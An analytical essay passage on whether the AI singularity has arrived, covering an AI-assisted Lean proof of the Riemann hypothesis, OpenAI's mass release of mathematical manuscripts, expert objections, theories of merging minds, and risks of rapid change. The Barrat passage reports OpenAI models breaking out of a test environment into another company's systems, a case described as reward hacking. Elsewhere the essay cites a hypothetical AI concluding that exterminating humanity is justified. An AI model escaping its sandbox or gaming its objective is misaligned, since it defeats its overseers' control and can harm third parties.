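Clark acknowledged that the scenario assumes AI keeps getting better, and that so much growth would require new industries and inventions. The scenario therefore describes what the economy might look like if AI transformed it, and cannot be evidence that AI is doing so. Critics can still compare it with actual growth. If the economy grew by only 2% a year after inflation for the next two years, it would need to grow by about 17% in each of the following two to reach $44 trillion in today's money.

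### The Riemann hypothesis

The best evidence for any of the statements appeared after most of them. The Riemann zeta function is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots$$

extended to complex numbers $s$ for which the sum itself has no finite value. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the function is zero only at the negative even integers and at points whose real part is 1/2. The positions of these zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. If the hypothesis is true, the standard formula for estimating that number cannot be wrong by more than about 1.1 million.

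On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof. He had worked on it with an internal version of the company's model Claude from 6 October to 16 November, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). Instead of a conventional paper, he released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel uses basic logical axioms to check that the argument has no gaps. Several outlets also reported a 250,000-page version in ordinary language, but Alpöge has since said that this figure was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

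Such a check could still mislead if the code stated the wrong theorem, relied on an unproved assumption or exploited a bug in the kernel. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) addressed these concerns within a day. Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. For two of them, there are formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

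In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) of the University of Waterloo reports a separate check, which found that all 175,187 files compile and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He ran the check with an Anthropic tool, Claude Code, but Lean's kernel and a second, independently written one verified the proof. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that nobody had shown a serious error in the original by 1 December. Calling this a claimed proof is therefore too cautious, because computers have checked its logic more strictly than referees check most published mathematics.

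People do not yet understand the proof, though. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts that the proof is formally verified but expects that reaching "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. The institute offers $1 million for a solution. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, and it has not decided what to do about a proof found with AI. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page account of the central argument on 2 December.

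International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. In a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what a very good mathematician and an AI system can do together in six weeks than of what the system could do alone.

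There may also be a human proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown other mathematicians his work on the problem months earlier. His 900-page draft, written without AI, became public on the same day as Alpöge's proof, and mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, a person could solve the problem without AI in 2026, and AI's main contribution was speed.

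Mathematicians also disagree about whether the proof contains the kind of idea they had hoped for, and whether anyone can tell yet. Terence Tao said in March that they prize the problem partly because they expect a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Root.cz's description of the argument sounds like such a connection. It says the argument links the primes to elliptic curves and builds objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be large. A non-zero whole number divisible by a million cannot be smaller than a million, so combining the two constraints can yield an answer. Once people have read the argument properly, it should be clearer whether this is the kind of new concept that Klainerman doubts AI can invent.

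The episode fits Clark's definition quite well. Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October, and six weeks of work by Alpöge and Claude has created another backlog. But the definition is too easy to meet, since no mathematician could keep up with all of mathematics in 1990 either. AI also helps people catch up, as it did when Sernau's group removed 99.6% of the proof in five days.

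### Which thesis each statement meets

This table sets the statements against the modest and strong forms of Yudkowsky's three theses: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion.

| Statement | Satisfies | Does not satisfy | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk, February 2025, January and July 2026 | Nothing that anyone can check | Any of the three, for lack of a definition | Nothing, until he says what he means |
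| Hassabis | Modest accelerating change | The other two, which he seems to place ahead | Several years in which AI agents barely improve |
| Altman | Modest accelerating change, and a modest intelligence explosion, since AI already helps to build AI | The strong event horizon, because he predicts that the result will be "awesome for the world" | Models improving no faster in 2028 than now, although AI does far more of the research |
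| The Collisons | Modest accelerating change in the founding of firms | The other two, on which Stripe's data have no bearing | Sign-ups and early revenue at Stripe growing no faster than before 2026 |
| Clark | Modest accelerating change in mathematics | The strong event horizon, because he discusses a scenario for 2030 | Science outside mathematics and computing moving no faster by 2030 |
| Musk, November 2026 | The modest event horizon, if superintelligence exists | The strong intelligence explosion, because a proof is not a better AI system | A wide range of intellectual tasks at which experts still beat the best models |

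Musk's November statement already fails its test. For example, leading models still fail some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks. Shivam reports that Anthropic, whose model helped with the proof, said earlier in 2026 that its models still had large gaps in judgement when choosing goals.

The surprise at the Riemann proof gives some support to the strong event horizon. Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's prize problems by the end of the year. But about one in ten of the events that good forecasters rate at 10% should happen, so it would take a long run of such surprises to show that forecasting has broken down. The surprise was also only about the date, since nearly every mathematician already believed that the hypothesis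 was true.

None of the statements comes with evidence for a strong intelligence explosion. Understanding AI suggests that the proof might foreshadow faster progress, because proving the hypothesis resembles the mathematical optimisation used to improve AI models. That is possible, but Lean can check whether a step works within minutes or hours, while many ideas in AI research can be tested only with an expensive training run. The proof fits the narrow kind of acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer.

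The release dates of new models look more like a runaway, at least at first. Shivam cites figures compiled by Forbes, in which Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, 186 days to its next leading model, then 73 to the one after that. Each gap was about 40% as long as the one before. If that had continued, infinitely many releases would have followed within another 49 days, but the gap has averaged about 60 days across 2026. One would expect this from Ord's argument about minimum generation times, although release dates are a crude measure because companies choose them partly for marketing.

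### Replies from researchers

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the threshold had not been reached and that he doubted Altman really believed it had. He pointed out that Altman had recently said AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This is a good reply to the claim that a strong intelligence explosion is under way, because if people still do most of the research, they still largely determine its speed. It is a weaker reply to the view, held by Kurzweil, that the singularity is a long period with a quiet beginning. Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of its research and development in August also suggests that Altman's date may be too late.

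The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made the same point: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." The objection applies most strongly to the Collisons, whose only evidence is rapid progress.

Gary Marcus complained that none of these executives had defined the singularity. That was fair in the summer and still applies to Musk and Altman, but it applies less to Clark, who has offered a definition, though it is too weak. Marcus also points to what he calls the "Klarna Effect", in which employers boast of using AI to cut staff and later quietly rehire people. Where this happens, AI was worse at those jobs than the employers had claimed. That counts against predictions of sudden abundance, but an intelligence explosion could still start inside two or three AI companies while other employers were rehiring. Marcus also says that no singularity will happen this decade, a prediction that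 puts him at greater risk of being proved wrong than most of the people he criticises.

The economist Ajay Agrawal argued that AI systems "do not want anything" and that any purpose they display comes from the people who set their objectives. Even if he is right, the argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on machines wanting anything, because a company could start the same cycle of self-improvement by instructing its models to build better models.

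Shivam reports comments that experts made to Business Insider. Of these experts, only James Barrat, who has written about the dangers of AI for years, agreed with Altman. His evidence was an incident in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To Barrat, this meant that AI had already "slipped from our control". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge described the same behaviour as reward hacking, meaning that the models used illegitimate means to pursue the test score they had been given as a goal, and did not set goals of their own. This description is sound but only partly answers Barrat, because a system can be out of control while it pursues a goal that people chose. The better answer is that OpenAI lost control of only some of its systems, and people regained it after several days, whereas a singularity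 would require them to lose control of the course of technology.

### Driving, cats and uneven skills

Musk had called the arrival of superintelligence undeniable, and Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, disputed this within hours. NDTV (2026) reports that he pointed out that there is still no level-5 autonomous driving, meaning driving in all conditions without human help. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, while companies such as Musk's have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training, and that robots would compare even less well with cats.

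People who replied to LeCun objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. The second objection is stronger, because LeCun holds the machine to a higher standard than the novice. Level 5 automation means driving in all conditions, and few parents would let a teenager with 20 hours of practice drive through a blizzard at night.

The first objection explains only part of the gap he describes. Seventeen years contain about 100,000 waking hours, and a billion hours of driving data is 10,000 times as much. Machines do seem to learn such skills from far more data than people need. But whether a system is superintelligent depends on how well it performs, regardless of how much data it learned from. Needing so much data matters more in fields where data are scarce and hard to produce.

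In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) expects people to look back on the proof as the moment when they realised that AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest kind of human thinking. LeCun's examples do not count against this view, because a system can be superhuman at one skill and weak at another. A pocket calculator is superhuman at long division even though it can't recognise a cat. Alpöge's guidance and Masullo's draft are better reasons to doubt Yates's view.

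Weaknesses count against a claim about nearly every task only if there are enough of them and they are of the right kind. LeCun's examples, driving and jumping onto a shelf, are mostly matters of perception and movement, which the usual definition of superintelligence leaves out. Intellectual tasks would have served him better. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast, and either failure would be a more direct objection to Musk. Musk's inference has a worse problem, because he drew a conclusion about intelligence in general from one spectacular success.

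Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney reject the comparison between human and machine intelligence. In their view, quoted by The Week, there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing", and people see a mind in AI systems only because the systems talk as people do. They are right that a single ranking hides a great deal, but comparing people and machines one task at a time, as METR does, is still meaningful. An intelligence explosion doesn't depend on a single ranking either, since it needs machines that are very good at AI research, and these could be bad at everything else.

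A related objection is that current models do not keep learning from their work, a gap that Bostrom raised. In the Riemann project, Alpöge and Claude worked around this by adding each result they proved in Lean to a library that later steps could use. But a library of lemmas about the zeta function will not make Claude better at designing experiments, and Anthropic would have to train it again for that.

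A missing skill would be a bottleneck in the intelligence explosion only if the loop needs it. Driving is probably not needed in a loop that consists of writing and testing software. Clark described a wider loop, in which better AI leads to discoveries, discoveries lead to better infrastructure, and better infrastructure makes more capable AI possible. Somebody has to build that infrastructure, so LeCun's remark about robots is a stronger objection to Clark's lecture than to the post he was answering.

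## The singularity as enlightenment and unification

People who welcome the singularity usually hope for more than faster science. Kurzweil and Amodei both hope for enlightenment, but in different senses. Kurzweil expects the universe to wake up, as minds grow larger and perhaps join together. Amodei hopes that AI will bring humanity sooner to democracy and the rule of law, a hope that goes back to the eighteenth-century Enlightenment, when European thinkers trusted human reason instead of tradition and revelation.

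In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), Immanuel Kant described enlightenment as growing up. Immature people cannot use their own understanding without someone else's guidance, and Kant thought they usually lack courage more than intelligence. His examples were relying on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience and a doctor for diet. Someone connected to a vastly greater mind might know the answer to every question and still be immature by this standard, because the greater mind would be doing the understanding. Kurzweil would reply that after the merger the greater mind would be the person's own.

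### How minds are supposed to join

Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each with its own way of storing information:

1. physics and chemistry, in the structure of atoms and molecules;
2. biology, in DNA;
3. brains, in patterns of neurons;
4. technology, in the designs of hardware and software;
5. the merger of human technology with human intelligence, in brains and machines together;
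6. the waking of the universe, in matter and energy at large.

The Singularity begins with the fifth epoch. Robots about the size of blood cells would enter the brain through its capillaries and connect neurons to computers outside the head. The artificial part of the mind would then keep growing until it did nearly all of a person's thinking. In the sixth epoch, intelligence spreads out from the Earth and uses ordinary matter for computing. Kurzweil thinks this task falls to humans because nobody has found signs of another civilisation doing it. The lack of signs could also mean that civilisations never get that far.

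Musk and Altman also talk about merging with machines, but Kahn reports that they see it as people's only hope of controlling superintelligence. This defensive motive gives no grounds for expecting greater unity.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, described a similar sequence decades earlier. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955, the year he died, matter gives rise to life and life to thought, and consciousness deepens as matter gets more complex. Human thought forms a layer around the planet, which he called the noosphere by analogy with the biosphere. Because the Earth is a sphere, a growing population cannot keep spreading out, so people crowd together and their minds grow closer. In a 1947 essay he counted radio, television and the first electronic computers as part of this process. The process ends at the Omega Point, where all consciousness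 converges. Teilhard thought that love, rather than crowding alone, would unite people, and that Omega, which he identified with God, already exists and draws them towards it.

The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen describes a global brain made up of all the people on Earth and the computers and networks that connect them. His version requires neither robots in the brain nor God. In a brain, connections that often carry signals grow stronger, and Heylighen wanted the web to learn in the same way. In 1996 he and Johan Bollen reported a test on a small web of common English nouns whose links started out random. Whenever a visitor clicked from one word to another, the program strengthened that link and the link back. If the visitor went on to a third word, the program also strengthened a shortcut from the first word to the third. Related words became linked to one another, although nobody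 had designed the arrangement.

| | What joins minds | What happens to the individual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil | A physical connection between brains and computers | Grows, mostly in its artificial part |
| Teilhard | Crowding on a finite planet, then love, with God drawing people on | Becomes more fully a person through union with others |
| Heylighen | Networks that strengthen the links people use | Stays separate and acts as one part of a larger system |

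Only Heylighen's account describes something people have already partly built. The internet lets strangers solve problems together, but it also brings together people who enjoy being angry about the same things, and a rule that strengthens whatever people use will strengthen quarrels as easily as agreements.

Exchanging messages is also different from sharing a mind. A fast enough connection might make one mind out of two, and the most suggestive evidence for this comes from operations that may have split one mind into two. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres that links the two halves of the brain. In some experiments, each half of a patient's brain then responded as if it did not know what the other half had seen. Researchers still dispute whether such patients have two minds. Kurzweil's direct connection could therefore,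 in principle, unite people in a way that a telephone cannot. But his mechanism connects each brain to computers, and connecting brains to each other would be a further step that people might not want to take.

### Whether the merged person survives

In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), a collection of statements by AI executives, futurists and philosophers, Susan Schneider objects that the person might not survive the merger. She argues that even if microchips could replace the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness without destroying it, after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you". People who enhance themselves might end their lives without knowing it. Asking them afterwards would not help, because whoever remained could have all the old memories and sincerely report having survived.

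Kurzweil answers that a person is a pattern, not a particular collection of molecules. The body replaces much of its matter over the years, while the pattern continues. In the Fortune collection, he describes putting language and purpose into machines as "a way of us expanding who we are", and adds that expanding how we think defines humans.

The pattern view deals with the worry that silicon cannot continue a life that began in flesh. Schneider worries about how *much* changes, and the pattern view may even support her, because a merger that makes the pattern a thousand times larger and changes how it reasons might well not preserve it. Kurzweil could adopt a weaker condition, that each day's mind must grow out of the previous day's. A woman of fifty meets that condition with respect to her five-year-old self, though the two have little in common.

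That condition is reasonable but has awkward results. If a clinic scanned a brain and ran two copies, both would have grown out of the original in the same way, but two people cannot both be identical to one. Unification raises the reverse problem. If a million people pooled their memories in a single mind, it would have grown out of all of them, and it's hard to say whether a million people had survived or none. Kurzweil's definition of humans doesn't help because it is about the species, which could go on expanding even if everyone who merged had died by merging.

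Schneider's objection has little force against modest enhancements, such as a somewhat better memory. But the fifth epoch requires radical ones, and nobody knows how much change a person can survive.

### Amodei and Kissinger on human reason

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. This vision does not depend on merging of any kind. Amodei rejects what he calls "the Singularity", a world transformed within seconds or days, because cells, animals and building sites are slow however intelligent the people in charge are.

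He proposes instead to estimate the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much being smarter helps with a given task. He thinks the returns are high in biology. He guesses that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the progress there. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria for some 25 years before anyone realised that it could be used for general gene editing, so he infers that cleverer researchers could have realised this sooner. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The returns are lower where data are missing, systems are chaotic or people have to agree.

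At the end of the essay, Amodei argues that basic intuitions about fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy, "if taken to their logical conclusion", lead to the rule of law, democracy and "Enlightenment values". He argues that humanity was already heading that way, at least as a statistical tendency, and that AI can get it there faster.

He is more guarded in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he describes "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He thinks it is deeply unclear whether human institutions are mature enough to handle so much power, though he considers the odds good if people act decisively and carefully. Kant would have recognised his worry that AI systems that watch a person's every move could end up "puppeting" that person, even if nobody intended harm.

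Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, had already raised a more basic doubt in *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), an essay for *The Atlantic*. A conference talk about a program that would soon challenge champions at the board game Go led him to wonder about machines that acquire knowledge by processes of their own and apply it to ends "for which there may be no category of human understanding". He asked whether human history might go the way of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture they could not comprehend.

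Kissinger argued that algorithms are mathematical interpretations of data, and so "do not explain the underlying reality that produces them". He wrote that the world therefore becomes more transparent and more mysterious at once. The Enlightenment taught people to accept a claim because they could follow the reasons for it. If they act on a machine's answers without reasons, they are relying on authority again, even if the answers are usually right. Yuk Hui's *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* (2019) summarises the irony that technology rooted in Enlightenment thought is superseding the philosophy behind it.

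Amodei and Kissinger disagree less than their titles suggest, because they judge AI by different standards. Amodei mostly looks at results, such as cured diseases and fairer courts, whereas Kissinger asks whether people still know why they believe what they believe. Both could turn out to be right. The promise of enlightenment therefore contains at least four claims, and each could be true while others are false:

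1. Knowledge will grow much faster.
2. People will understand the new knowledge.
3. Everyone will share its benefits.
4. Values will converge.

### The 722 manuscripts

Mathematics is the best place to test the first two claims, because mathematicians have unusually clear standards for what counts as a result. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model tried about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each family counts as one result, that makes about 1,100 hours.

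Several of the claims concern famous problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* mentions a proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. The Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that this would be "an instant Fields Medal" for a human, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, cites a count by which the release covers 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. He also notes that the model mostly worked from a single prompt, so OpenAI was not trying especially hard.

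OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day and corrected others whose flaws had invalidated their conclusions, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Even if he is too optimistic and half of the results without a Lean proof fail, about 260 of the 372 main results would still stand. That is an extraordinary number for one release, so the first claim looks true in mathematics.

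The second claim has much weaker support. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, Infobae reports, although Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and plans to pay for workshops on understanding the major results.

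A computer-checked proof doesn't close the gap. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians who study the paper are learning a proof that no computer has checked, and few people have read the Lean proof.

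Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to decide whether the statement matches what was announced. In late October OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, with related material on other theories. The company described one construction as a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of fundamental particles. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects that it cannot be one because it has no Higgs field, the part of the Standard Model that gives particles their mass.

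Work on the zeta function shows that a result can be of little use apart from its method. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the full Riemann hypothesis, which rules out any zeros with a real part above 1/2. The 7/8 result in OpenAI's October paper follows immediately, so if mathematicians keep reading that paper, it will be for the method.

Mathematicians have faced a smaller version of this problem. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. William Thurston, a Fields medallist, later wrote that people were uneasy about the proof because they wanted to understand it as well as know that the theorem is true.

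This differs somewhat from what Kissinger feared, because a proof is a reason, and anyone can study it once it is public. People lack time and a readable account. If each family of results took one expert a month to digest, a single expert would need 31 years to get through them all, but 372 experts could do it in a month. AI can also write better explanations and shorter proofs. The backlog is permanent only if models keep producing results faster than people can absorb them, even with help.

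Kissinger's objection is stronger outside mathematics. When a model predicts that a drug will work or that a borrower will default, there may be no proof to study. A language model can write out reasons for its answer, unlike the Go program that Kissinger heard about, but those reasons may not be what produced the answer. Amodei hopes that researchers will learn to look inside AI systems and check them for hidden biases, which nobody can do with a human judge. If they succeed, machine decisions could become easier to examine than human ones, and Kissinger's argument would be much weaker.

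### Who gets the benefits

Amodei is less confident about sharing the benefits than about making the discoveries, because economies depend on institutions as well as intelligence, and officials can be corrupt. He is most hopeful about health, where campaigns run from the top have already eradicated smallpox. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI.

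He hopes that developing countries might grow by 20% a year, twice the rate that several East Asian economies sustained in the late twentieth century. He calls this "a dream scenario" and says it will not happen by default. Income per head is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. If the population did not grow, 20% annual growth would raise $2,000 to about $12,400 in ten years, roughly China's present level, and to today's American level in 20. If the American economy meanwhile grew at 9.4% a year, as in Clark's scenario, sub-Saharan Africa would need about 39 years to catch up, so large income differences would remain for a generation even if his hope came true.

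In the later essay, Amodei worries more about inequality within rich countries. He thinks AI could displace workers across most office jobs at once and leave some of them in an "underclass". He also thinks concentrated wealth could let a few people control governments. He proposes progressive taxes and large donations, and says he and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If sharing the gains depends on taxes and pledges, though, politics will decide whether the third claim comes true, and faster discovery cannot guarantee it.

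OpenAI released its manuscripts under an open licence, so anyone may use the results. But it did not release the model or the prompts, International Business Times reports. Other people therefore cannot yet put their own questions to the model.

The results also draw on work that people had shared freely. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* cites an analysis in which 37 of the papers refer 120 times to the work of Osamu Fujino of Kyoto University. Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that this openness may not last. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first, which gives researchers a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves. Such secrecy would make mathematicians more isolated and could deprive future models of the ideas they build on.

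### Whether values converge

The fourth claim comes closest to unity, because people can share knowledge and wealth while still wanting incompatible things. Amodei's case for convergence starts from the premise that children should not die of preventable diseases, which hardly anyone disputes. He thinks it is then easy to argue that everyone's children have an equal right to this protection, and from there that people should work together to provide it.

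The philosopher Peter Singer gave a general version of this argument in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). People who try to justify their actions to others have to give reasons that others can accept, and "because it benefits me" is not such a reason. Once they reason this way, consistency leads them to count other people's interests as equal to their own, first in the tribe, then in the nation and finally everywhere. Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, which may take people further than they meant to go. If he is right, one might expect a superintelligence to follow this reasoning further than people have.

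In his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could excel at all of these and use them to make as many paper clips as possible without making any mistake in its reasoning, because no fact about the world contradicts a goal.

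The dispute is partly about what "reason" means. If it includes the ability to judge which ends are worth pursuing, as Kant believed, then a system whose only goal is to make paper clips is not fully rational, however well it plans. But that would be little comfort to people living alongside it, because its power comes from the skills in Bostrom's definition of intelligence.

Singer's argument also assumes that reasoners want to justify themselves to others, which may not be true of machines. A system without that wish would never start on the line of reasoning he describes. Amodei likewise starts from "basic human intuitions". His argument describes where reasoning leads those who already have such intuitions, so it is compatible with Bostrom's thesis. Current models may well have something like these intuitions. Amodei says that models pick up a vast range of humanlike motivations from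 the human writing in their training data. Bostrom's thesis is only about what is possible, so it does not show that a system trained this way will have inhuman goals.

However, good starting points do not guarantee good conclusions. In his second essay, Amodei considers the possibility that an AI system takes moral ideas to extremes and decides that exterminating humanity is justified because humans eat animals. Such a system would have started from a decent concern for animals. More reasoning would make things worse unless it also led the system to question its conclusion.

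Amodei's political proposals suggest that he does not rely on reason alone to produce convergence, even among people. He calls the values of fairness and cooperation "a winning strategy", but he sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace, and he notes that better propaganda and surveillance would help autocrats. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to secure military superiority through AI and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support.

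Altman has raised the same problem about machines. In a podcast interview that Fortune quotes, he said that the question of alignment always comes back to "aligned to whose values?", and asked what happens if different parts of humanity disagree. This is a difficulty for his own plan, which is to align AI systems with what people collectively want, because there may be no such thing. Suppose that three equally large groups rank freedom, equality and safety as follows:

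| | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | Freedom | Equality | Safety |
| Group 2 | Equality | Safety | Freedom |
| Group 3 | Safety | Freedom | Equality |

Two of the three groups prefer freedom to equality, two prefer equality to safety, and two prefer safety to freedom. Whichever value the system puts first, a majority would prefer another. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, a leading figure of the Enlightenment, discovered this paradox. Everyone in the example may be rational and agree on the facts, so a superintelligence could not resolve the paradox by reasoning better or knowing more. It could only propose compromises, which people would still have to agree to.

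Mathematicians' reactions to AI in 2026 are a small test of whether new knowledge brings people together. On 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal signed a statement that AI companies were harming mathematics by treating its problems as benchmarks. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics called on researchers to stop working with OpenAI and return to a science centred on human understanding, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. Michael Douglas of Harvard welcomed the same release as the start of a new era. Mathematicians have a common training and largely agree on what counts as a proof, but they disagree about what mathematics is for, and hundreds of new theorems have sharpened that disagreement.

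## The singularity as a destabilising event

People who fear the singularity disagree about what would go wrong. Some expect new technologies to arrive faster than governments can deal with them. Others worry about war between rival states, a company or government that nobody can hold to account, mass loss of income, or AI systems that no one can control. Each of the five has its own cause and its own point after which a society can no longer fix the problem by ordinary means.

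### Bill Joy's warning

In 1998 Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil and read part of his next book, which described a utopia but left Joy uneasy. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) pose a new kind of danger because a robot or an engineered organism, unlike a bomb, could copy itself. He also argued that one person could cause a catastrophe, since knowledge alone might be enough to misuse these technologies, whereas nuclear weapons take rare materials and a large organisation to make.

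Joy was most troubled by a passage Kurzweil had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy thought the bombings criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. Kaczynski imagined a future in which machines could do everything better than people. If people let the machines make the decisions, he argued, they would come to depend on them so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide". If people kept control, a tiny elite would hold it and would no longer need anyone else's work. Joy also quoted Moravec, who expected robot industries in a completely free market to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live.

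Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies. He was encouraged by the example of biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally before a 1972 treaty banned them. That precedent is weaker because the Soviet Union also signed the treaty, then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. Joy accepted that verifying relinquishment would be difficult, especially for technologies that companies develop for profit.

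Joy's friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied to Joy by recalling the 1950s, when enthusiasts predicted a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists predicted nuclear apocalypse. Joy also thought the breakthrough needed for molecular assemblers, machines that could build almost anything from molecules, was quite likely within 20 years, and nobody has made one. But his points about dependence, elites and arms races never relied on nanotechnology.

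### Change faster than institutions can respond

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask readers to imagine that the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 had all arrived in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb early in 1927. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis ends after 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led them to take a much riskier course.

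If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. The danger comes from uneven acceleration, because people cannot think, argue or learn ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century in which technology advanced as it really did but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Some institutions also have fixed timetables. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must give at least 15 days' notice of its advisory meetings, and it held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out.

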